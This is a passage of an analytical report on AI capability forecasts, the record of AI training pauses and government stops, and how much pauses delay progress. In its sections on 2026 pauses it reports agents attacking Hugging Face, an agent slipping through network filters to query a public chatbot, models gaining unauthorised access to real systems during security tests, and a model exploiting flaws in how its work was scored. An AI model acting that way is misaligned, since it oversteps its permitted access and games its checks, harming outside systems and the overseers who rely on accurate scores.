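| 24 | 16 h | 12 h 48 min | 8 h (bend) |
| 30 | 32 h | 21 h 20 min | 10 h 40 min |
| 36 | 64 h | 32 h (bend) | 12 h 48 min |

After a year, the curve with the lower ceiling is 20 percent below the exponential, and the curve with the higher ceiling is 6 percent below it. Counting failed human attempts changes METR's horizons by more than either gap, so a forecaster at that point could not tell whether the horizon would level off at 16 hours, level off at 64 hours, or keep growing without limit.

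Ge and colleagues also explain why growth might look exponential for years and then stop. They treat capability as the product of several technologies, each of which follows its own S-shaped curve. As one levels off, another takes over, and the product keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last curve bends. They fitted a version with two technologies, the base model and reasoning. Their fit put the base model's bend in November 2024 and reasoning's in June 2026, after which progress would level off unless researchers found another breakthrough of similar size.

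The simple sigmoid appears to fit better than METR's exponential, with a typical error of about 5 minutes against 18. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because they fitted their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimised percentage errors. Measured in minutes, a five-minute error counts the same for GPT-5 as for GPT-2, whose horizon was a matter of seconds, so the fitted curve mostly follows the latest few models. The sigmoid also has an extra adjustable number, and Ge and colleagues tested each curve only on the data used to fit it.

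Later models provide a better test. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling when it bends. GPT-5, released two months after the supposed bend, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The curve passes close to that point, so its ceiling can be no higher than about four and a half hours. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview from early January, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 50 minutes. That model had therefore passed the ceiling before Ge and colleagues published the curve.

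| Model | Release | Horizon measured by METR | Doubling every 7 months from GPT-5 | Doubling every 131 days from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 50 min | About 3¼ h | About 4 h |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min | About 3½ h | About 4½ h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | About 4 h | About 6 h |

METR measured GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 with its revised tasks, which give somewhat longer horizons. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon, for instance, was 2 hours 53 minutes on the old tasks and 3 hours 57 minutes on the new ones. If the same ratio applies to Claude Opus 4.6, its horizon on the old tasks would be about 8 hours 45 minutes, still nearly twice the ceiling.

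The simple sigmoid has therefore failed. The exponential that doubles every seven months did badly too, predicting less than half of Claude Opus 4.6's adjusted horizon. Even doubling every 131 days was too slow over this short period, though there are too few models, with horizons too uncertain, to establish a new rate.

The version with separate curves for the base model and reasoning is harder to reject. Ge and colleagues expected it to stay close to METR's exponential until July 2026, and by then frontier models had reached task lengths that METR's tasks could not measure reliably. Epoch AI's index, a better guide for this period, was still rising linearly in November. That counts against a plateau, but a few months of data cannot rule out one that begins gradually. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not that a plateau was certain. The table of hypothetical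 curves above supports their claim of fragility, even though progress since then has been faster than either curve predicted.

### The record of past forecasts

Forecasts of AI capabilities have more often been too slow than too fast. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a review by Grey and Segerie (2025), says that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. For example, anyone who extended METR's original seven-month doubling trend from early 2025 underestimated the following year's models.

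Specialists who already expected rapid progress also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. The AI Futures Project had given less than a 4 percent chance to the speed-up it later inferred from METR's findings.

The forum post on tenfold growth predicted that growth in time horizons would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. The reasoning is sound, since a company can increase spending on one kind of training very quickly only while that spending is a small part of the total. The slowdown has not yet appeared in METR's or Epoch AI's results, but the prediction covers another year.

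The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over more and more of AI research until they surpass people at it in 2027. Mowshowitz judges from the acceleration at Anthropic that actual progress is several months ahead of the scenario.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam compares the length of real tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time with the length that *AI 2027* implies for the same period. The scenario's figure is 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. Estimates that convert index scores into METR time horizons are also too high, by factors of 33 and 41.

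Mowshowitz and Naam can both be right, because they are comparing different things. AI can greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments in short pieces while people decide what to do next. *AI 2027* may therefore have underestimated the pace of research and greatly overestimated how long AI can work unaided on messy projects.

If real tasks were always 33 times shorter than benchmark tasks, models would handle long real-world tasks about five doublings later than the benchmark trend implies, a delay of less than two years at the recent rate. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If so, the benchmark trend overstates both the amount of useful work models can do and how fast it is growing. However, four months is a short period, and employees may give better models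 harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. A company planning its staffing would learn more from tracking its own tasks than from either forecast.

### Continuity and constancy of rate

The record supports continuity much better than it supports a constant rate. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose by a factor of 1.8 in about two months. At one doubling every 131 days, that gain would take just under four months, so the newer model was about two months ahead of trend. Reasoning models brought a larger jump in 2024. But Epoch AI's index has risen by about 30 points in total since then, which is five years of progress at the old rate, so no single step in that rise can have reached the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

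Changes in the rate have caused far larger forecast errors than sudden jumps have. At the old rate of 6 points a year, the index would have gained about 13 points between September 2024 and November 2026. It gained 30, and the difference equals nearly three years of progress at the old rate. A planner who had allowed for a sudden jump worth a few months of progress, but not for a faster rate, would have badly underestimated the gain, even without a dramatic release.

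The rate has clearly changed once in about seven years of measurements, around 2024, and may have changed again at Anthropic in late 2025. One or two changes are too few to estimate a frequency reliably, but if they are typical, planners should expect about one change over five years. Both changes were increases, so the data are almost no help in estimating the likelihood or size of a slowdown.

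## Pauses and freezes that have happened

A planner can instead estimate the chance of a slowdown from cases where companies or governments deliberately stopped AI work. Until mid-2026 there were very few. Then OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their frontier training twice in about four months.

### The 2023 letter and Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Work on smaller models and on safety could continue. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua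 Bengio and Stuart Russell. Worry about how fast laboratories were competing, rather than any accident, prompted the letter.

No developer followed the letter's call for a pause. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a new AI company in July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he did not present this as a response to the letter, and developers often leave months between their largest training runs. An idle period counts as a pause only if the developer would otherwise have been training, which outsiders can rarely check.

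Italy's data protection authority had more success with a narrower demand. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A software fault had exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details, and the authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on 28 April, about four weeks later, after explaining its use of data more fully, giving people a way to object to that use and adding an age check.

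The freeze applied only to deployment in Italy, and OpenAI continued training throughout. Its effect in Italy was brief. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. They also found that more people in Italy used tools to bypass internet blocks.

### OpenAI's two interruptions in 2026

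News reports give different dates and lengths for OpenAI's 2026 training pause, partly because the company stopped several activities at different times. On 20 July it discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

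OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its 18 August post gives no start date. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) puts the pause in late July, while *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) puts it in August. Both can be right, since a two-week pause that began between 20 and 31 July would have ended between 3 and 14 August.

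Some work stayed on hold for longer. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, a significant amount of this work was still paused, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold with no start date. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards for release.

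The two-week figure therefore covers only part of the interruption. It also leaves out a lasting overhead, because OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. If all of a developer's training carried that overhead while its computing power grew fourfold a year, the loss would equal about seven weeks of growth. That is an upper limit, since OpenAI monitors only some of its training this way, but it illustrates how a safeguard can delay a developer more than the pause that introduced it.

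OpenAI's second interruption began less than five weeks after it had described these improvements. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task found a gap in the network filters and sent queries to a public chatbot, although it was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. According to the company's account, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI first stopped the affected training run. It later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. OpenAI said it would resume after confirming the gap was closed and carrying out more staged attacks on the system.

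OpenAI's wider pause in training lasted between 6 and 11 days. OpenAI had announced it by 25 September, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the resumption to 1 October, 11 days after the incident. The pause looks much longer in some reports. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes OpenAI's announcement on 23 October that it had resumed training with internet access barred, and counting from the incident to that announcement gives almost five weeks.

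### Anthropic's pauses and its new restrictions

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) specifies that the company's summer pause covered "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Some reports implied a broader pause. Nolan, for example, writes that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, though some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a new monitoring tool.

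Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July because of incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It had begun reviewing transcripts that day and found the first signs of the problem. It soon restarted its internal evaluations, and by the end of August it had resumed external testing after a break of several weeks, Reuters reported.

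In the August post, Anthropic also describes earlier interruptions. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it rebuilt the underlying software, and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Companies can do any of this without announcing it, so a count based on public reports probably misses some pauses.

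Companies' promises to pause, and their withdrawal of those promises, have not reliably predicted whether they would pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Anthropic gave up its commitment to stop training models that crossed set danger thresholds. The company argued that a developer who paused while others continued might leave the world less safe. It then paused part of its training anyway. Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited the *Pacing the Frontier* letter for the summer pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies' own security incidents are a simpler explanation, although OpenAI also cited Astra's hacking ability.

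Anthropic's decision in November was different because no incident prompted it. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei explains that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and better protection for its model weights (the files that contain a trained model) before it trained the next generation. It therefore delayed pretraining from November to January, by at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research continued. One reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and might have spent the time on their later training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic has not published the schedule it would otherwise have followed.

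Amodei announced two other restrictions in the same essay. Anthropic will hold back new frontier models from general release until its filters against misuse improve. This voluntary deployment freeze has no set end date. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, compared with the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests for the industry.

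Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing". Ad hoc pauses are also hard to plan for. The timing of OpenAI's September pause, for example, depended on when an agent found a hole in a filter.

### Stops ordered by the US government

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company turned both models off for every customer to make sure it complied.

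Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* reports that the company considered the problem narrow and had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models remained available.

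The US government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, once Anthropic had added more safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Anthropic had already restored Mythos 5 for some users the week before, and Fable 5 returned from 1 July. Baran (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

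Shortly before the June order, the White House had created a milder, voluntary procedure. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) describes an executive order under which developers may give the government confidential access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. If most developers took part, planners could treat the review as a routine delay of up to a month. The Commerce Department's order was harder to anticipate because it took effect at once and had no end date.

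None of these measures stopped training. When Anthropic switched off its models, businesses that relied on Fable 5 lost access for almost three weeks, though the frontier did not fall. Companies that use AI therefore have reason to plan for losing access to a model even if they expect capabilities to keep rising.

### Moratoria on data centres

Local governments have restricted AI's supply of computing power more often than national governments have restricted AI itself, usually because of concerns about electricity, land or water. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when data centres were approaching about 7 percent of the country's electricity use. Existing centres kept running. The government ended the moratorium in January 2022 but approved only a small amount of new capacity at first and set strict efficiency requirements. Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality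 of Haarlemmermeer stopped new data centre construction in July 2019 and allowed it again a year later under tighter rules. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban on new data centres.

Developers can often respond to a local ban by building elsewhere. During and after Singapore's moratorium, many operators built across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor. A single local ban is therefore more likely to move computing power than to limit the total amount. Many simultaneous bans could slow its growth, but only after a delay unless they also covered projects already under construction.

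### Moratoria in other technologies

No government or agreement has stopped frontier AI training at every developer, so evidence about broad pauses has to come from other fields. Four well-known moratoria in those fields lasted much longer than any pause at an AI company.

| Moratorium | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–1961 | Test explosions by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | 34 months |
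| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Some experiments that combine genes from different organisms | 7 months |
| Bird flu, 2012–2013 | Experiments that could make H5N1 influenza spread more easily between mammals | 12 months |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017 | New US government funding for work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | 38 months |

Recombinant DNA research recovered quickly from a pause that began in 1974. That July, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment, including transfers of new antibiotic resistance into bacteria. Other work with the technique could continue with caution. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, researchers agreed to resume most of the postponed experiments under containment rules that became stricter as the danger increased. By 1978 scientists had produced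 human insulin in bacteria. The moratorium was short and narrow, and the few laboratories that had mastered the technique expected to resume, so their researchers had little reason to leave the field.

Nuclear testing surged when the test moratorium ended. The Soviet Union carried out 34 tests in 1958, none in the next two years, and 59 in the last four months of 1961. The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958, none in 1960, and 96 in 1962. Weapons designers on both sides had kept working during the moratorium, so they had new designs to try as soon as testing resumed. Some people fear a similar overhang after an AI pause. France had not joined the moratorium and tested its first bomb in 1960, so the pause also gave a follower time to catch up.

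Research on dangerous viruses recovered much more slowly. The scientists who stopped their bird flu experiments in January 2012 announced a 60-day pause, but it lasted a year. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding a wider group of experiments. It halted 21 projects and later exempted 10 of them. It lifted the restriction in December 2017, but two of the best-known bird flu projects were only about to resume in early 2019. In May 2025 an executive order again halted government funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. These projects depended on public money and had no customers waiting for results, so nobody had a strong commercial reason to make up the lost time.

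AI has more in common with the two fields that caught up. Companies expect large profits from better models, as biotechnology companies did from recombinant DNA, and rival governments see a strategic advantage in them, as they did in nuclear weapons. That makes a rapid recovery after an AI pause more likely than a slow one, at least if developers keep their staff and chips.

### The base rate of stops

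In the roughly 3.7 years from the 2023 letter to early December 2026, events at frontier developers fall into four groups.

| Kind of stop | Number | Length |
|---|---|---|
| One developer pauses part of its frontier training | 4 | About a week to at least six weeks |
| A government restricts the use of a frontier model | 2 | 18 days and about four weeks |
| One developer holds back new frontier models from general release | 1 | No end date |
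| Every developer pauses frontier training | 0 | None |

The count depends on what qualifies as a pause or freeze. It excludes Anthropic's brief interruptions to training in February and April, which were made to fix problems in the process. It also excludes Italy's January 2025 order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek and other national blocks on systems behind the frontier.

All four training pauses in the 3.7-year period happened after 20 July 2026, in its last tenth, so the average of about one a year is misleading. If pauses occurred independently at a constant rate, the chance of all four falling that late would be about 1 in 10,000. Either something changed in mid-2026 or the pauses had common causes, and probably both are true. Models had become capable enough to break out of their test environments, and both companies were investigating similar incidents. A planner who used the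 average since July, about ten a year, would be assuming that the problems of one summer will continue indefinitely.

For a pause by every developer, there are no cases to average. A standard way to estimate the chance of an event that has not yet happened is

chance within t years = 1 − (T / (T + t))^k

where T is the number of years without one. The exponent k depends on what the forecaster assumed before looking at the data. It is 1 if all rates seemed equally likely and 0.5 under a common alternative that gives more weight to low rates. With T at 3.7, the chance of an industry-wide pause in the next year is 21 percent for the first assumption and 11 percent for the second. Over three years, it is 45 or 26 percent.

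If the count instead begins in late 2012, when AlexNet drew attention to neural networks, T is about 14 and the chance for the next year falls to between 3 and 7 percent. The shorter period is more relevant because hardly anyone proposed a pause before 2023. But an annual chance as high as 55 percent would still leave a 5 percent probability of no industry-wide pause in those 3.7 years. Forecasters cannot rule out a chance of 1 percent or of 50 percent from the count alone, so they have to rely mainly on political evidence, such as whether governments are negotiating a slowdown.

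The length of such a pause is equally uncertain. Companies have stopped for weeks, but they were fixing particular security problems and could decide for themselves when to resume. The moratoria in other fields lasted from 7 to 38 months, but they are a biased sample because people forget the proposals that scientists and governments ignored. Announced lengths are also unreliable, and it is safer to treat them as minimums. The bird flu researchers' 60-day pause lasted a year, OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold after the company's two-week pause had ended, and Anthropic has promised only that its delay will last at least six weeks.

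## How much a pause delays capabilities

A pause usually delays AI capabilities by less than its own length. Progress depends on training compute, algorithms, experiments and research labour, and most pauses stop only one of these. While Anthropic delays its next pretraining run, for example, its smaller-scale research continues. The length of the delay in capabilities depends on what developers can still do during the pause and how quickly they can use the results afterwards.

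### A one-year pause worked through

Suppose a capability index stands at 150 and gains 14 points a year, half from growth in training compute and half from better algorithms. Every developer then stops training frontier models for a year. The table shows three ways the frontier could recover.

| | No pause | Everything stops | Algorithm research continues | Research continues and chips accumulate |
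|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause begins | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Last day of the pause | 164 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| First new models | 164 | 150 | 157 | 164 |
| One year later | 178 | 164 | 171 | 178 |
| Lasting lag | None | 1 year | 6 months | None |

If a one-year pause stops everything, including research and chip purchases, developers resume at the same level and speed as before and stay a year behind where they would have been. If they keep improving their algorithms during the pause, the first models after it use a year of better methods, which halves the delay. If they also keep buying chips and use them all as soon as the pause ends, they catch up completely.

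With full recovery, the index rises 14 points in one step. A planner who had adjusted to the pause would face a second discontinuity, equal to a year of past progress, although a return to the old trend would not count as one under AI Impacts' method. The step would be smaller if developers could use their new algorithms to improve models they had already trained. The index could then rise by up to 7 points during the pause, and if it rose by all 7, only the 7 points from compute would be left for the step afterwards.

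The equal split between compute and algorithms is an illustration, but it is close to one estimate. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. These figures attribute just under half of progress to algorithms. The estimate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. Across that range, the lag would be three to eight months if algorithm research continues.

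### What decides the recovery path

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a restriction on training to cause rapid progress later. First, the restriction must end suddenly, or developers must find a way around it. Second, developers must be able to catch up with where they would have been without the restriction. If they can only resume at the old rate, there is no overhang.

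One way to think about the second condition is to ask how good a model of GPT-4's size would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, chips matter most, and a developer with enough of them can catch up quickly. If it would have been much worse, the research and experience of the following years mattered more. AI Impacts expects the truth to lie between full catch-up and mere resumption, but does not know where.

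Developers are less likely to catch up fully after a pause because they miss the experience of training intermediate models. A training run goes better if the developer has already completed one a tenth of the size. After a two-year pause, a developer that could afford a run 16 times as large as its last one might first do one four times as large to find problems that appear at larger scale. Some algorithmic improvements also work only at larger scales, so researchers who cannot train larger models may find fewer of them.

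Better models also help developers build the next ones by speeding up research, bringing in revenue, attracting investors and staff, and generating data. A pause interrupts all of this, so developers would probably accumulate fewer resources than they would have without it.

How a restriction ends matters as much as what developers can do afterwards. It could end abruptly if it expires, a court overturns it, or a government panics about a rival's progress. A regulator could instead raise the limit gradually. Suppose that, after the one-year pause in the table, the regulator let training compute grow eightfold a year instead of fourfold. Developers would take two years to use up the accumulated compute, and the index would rise by 17.5 points a year in the meantime. They would still recover the progress lost on compute, but compute would not cause a sudden jump.

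Some restrictions leave little or no overhang. If a policy makes chips more expensive or blocks new data centres, companies accumulate fewer chips. A planner who hears of a pause should therefore check whether chip purchases have stopped along with training.

### Compute that grows during a pause

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models what happens when a laboratory waits while its compute keeps growing. Capability F runs from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It grows at the rate

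dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

where K is total compute, x is the share spent on capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research is with the current model. In Gan's main scenario, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research (ε = 0.5). Without a pause, the laboratory goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months.

A laboratory that starts a year late has four times as much compute. It can follow the original path, exactly a year behind, with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it goes back to using half, research runs twice as fast as it would have at the same stage, and the laboratory makes up part of the delay. Gan's equation gives these results for a 12-month pause after which the laboratory returns to its usual research share:

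| Pause begins | Final milestone reached | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | Month 18 | None |
| Month 0 | Month 23.2 | 5.2 months |
| Month 9 | Month 26.1 | 8.1 months |
| Month 15 | Month 28.6 | 10.6 months |

The same year-long pause delays the final milestone about twice as much if it begins at month 15 instead of month 0, because the laboratory has less work left in which to make up time with its extra compute. The scenario's main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact number of months.

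A later pause is not always safer. In Gan's model, safety research may be more productive later, when AI systems are stronger, and its results have less time to become outdated. But waiting leaves the earlier stages of development unprotected, and a late pause cannot undo an earlier failure.

A laboratory does not have to use its extra compute to catch up after a pause. Gan describes a policy under which the laboratory first spends all its compute on safety research. It then follows the original development path, using a smaller share of its compute for research and the rest for customers and more safety work. Under this policy, the full delay persists. A planner therefore needs to know which rules will apply after a pause as well as how long the pause will last.

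Growing compute also makes an international pause harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that agree to stop when one is six months behind the other. At first, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret, because much of its progress comes from the leader's ideas and would fade as the gap closed. After 24 months, its compute would have grown enough to cut this to 5.74 months.

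The leader then has less time to detect and answer a violation, so the agreement needs more monitoring. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan chose the numbers as an illustration, but if the pattern holds, an agreed pause becomes more fragile as the overhang grows, so it could be most likely to collapse when the jump would be largest.

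### Slower growth in compute

A government or a shortage of money could slow the growth of compute without stopping it. Whitfill and colleagues ask how much this would delay METR's time horizons. They start from two equations:

- Y = F(A × C)
- dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of algorithms, and E is the compute used for experiments. In the first equation, the time horizon depends on effective compute. In the second, algorithmic progress depends on experiments, where β is how much harder new ideas become to find and λ is how much extra experiments help.

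In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If training and experimental compute grow together, and the time horizon follows a power law in effective compute, then the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. With the values Whitfill and colleagues use, each tenfold increase in both training and experimental compute raises the time horizon about 7.7-fold. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

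Algorithms may therefore not keep contributing their 7 points a year during a pause. If experimental compute stops growing, algorithmic progress slows too, although it takes months to settle at its new rate. A year-long halt to growth in all research compute would then delay capabilities by between six months and a year. If only large training runs stop and experimental compute keeps growing, six months remains the better estimate.

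Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of published models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses nearly the same algorithms at several sizes. Time horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, across about four orders of magnitude of compute. After the researchers adjusted for how efficiently the developers had used their compute, a single slope explained about 95 percent of the variation within each family. However, the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider two families decisive evidence.

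The forecast uses estimates of OpenAI's research and training compute from 2018 to 2025, based on the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. From then to 2030, it uses OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by *The Information*. After 2030, compute is assumed to grow at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute growth slows from about 2028.

The slowdown delays AI with a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them must come after compute growth slows. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for returns that diminish with scale, the delay to a one-week time horizon rose from two years to seven.

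These dates now look too late, because time horizons have grown much faster than the seven-month doubling used in the forecast. If they keep doubling every 131 days, a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability would arrive around November 2027, before the assumed slowdown begins, and the slowdown could delay only harder milestones.

Progress has also tracked compute growth less closely than the model implies. Growth in chip purchases slowed after 2023 while the capability index sped up, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Compute used for experiments may explain part of the difference. Tadepalli argues that when AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them proportionally more chips for experiments. Accounting for those extra chips lowers AI's share of the acceleration from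 METR's figure of 80 percent to less than half.

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately leave research labour out of their main calculation, which is the model's largest omission. The calculation therefore excludes the possibility that AI researchers could drive a self-sustaining acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. Adding human researchers changes the result little, since halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. But if AI labour can replace scarce compute, the real delay could be much shorter.

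### Waiting periods

In the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, requiring developers to wait before using each new AI model for AI research delays the full automation of that research by roughly the length of the wait, and delays later milestones by more. A single delay to pretraining has almost no effect.

| Restriction | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
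| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
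| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland's estimates are medians of wide distributions. Those for the 60- to 90-day wait assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same takeoff model, so the similar results are not independent evidence.

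A pause delays capabilities by less than its full length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research and a company waits 14 days before using it. In those 14 days, researchers using the old model do the work that would have taken seven days with the new one, so the company loses seven days.

But the company loses another week at each later model. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) considers a case in which six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. If each generation doubled the speed of research, six two-week waits would set the company back 42 days in total, while a single six-week hold on one such model would set it back only 21 days.

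A delay to pretraining sets capabilities back even less, because the company can keep using its newest model and continue the rest of its research. This fits Lifland's estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay set capabilities back by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The effect of a fixed wait also grows as progress speeds up. When the index gains 14 points a year, a model that is 60 days old is 2.3 points behind the newest one. At five times that rate, it is 11.5 points behind, and the company gives up much more by using it. The estimated delay is therefore longer for automating white-collar work, which comes later in the takeoff, than for automating AI research. For the same reason, a required lag of several months would have larger effects if takeoff is fast, as Lifland and colleagues note. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development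 should expect a smaller delay from the same rule.

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposed waiting period would not provide the extra year or two he hopes to gain from pacing. They find that extending the wait from 14 to 60 days adds 89 days of delay, or about 1.9 days for each extra day of waiting. If that ratio held for longer waits, delaying superintelligence by a year would take a waiting period of about six months.

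The estimates also depend on which models a rule covers. Amodei's proposal applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might release a series of smaller improvements, each below the threshold. To prevent this, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each saved version of a model with the last model to complete its wait, so that small gains eventually add up and trigger a new waiting period.

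annawang would start the clock when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, and would set the wait at 10 days to begin with, perhaps rising to 90. Developers could keep training the model during that time. Blocking training as well would give them a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and it would leave an algorithmic overhang.

### Research compute caps

A cap on research compute slows progress immediately, whereas most of the delay from a waiting period comes later. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Companies could still use their newest models for research under this plan, but the chips running those AI researchers would count towards the limit. The cap would therefore restrict AI labour as well as experiments.

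Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research. Capping this share at 15 percent cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, research compute returns to its old level in about a year. From then on, it stays about a year behind where it would have been without the cap.

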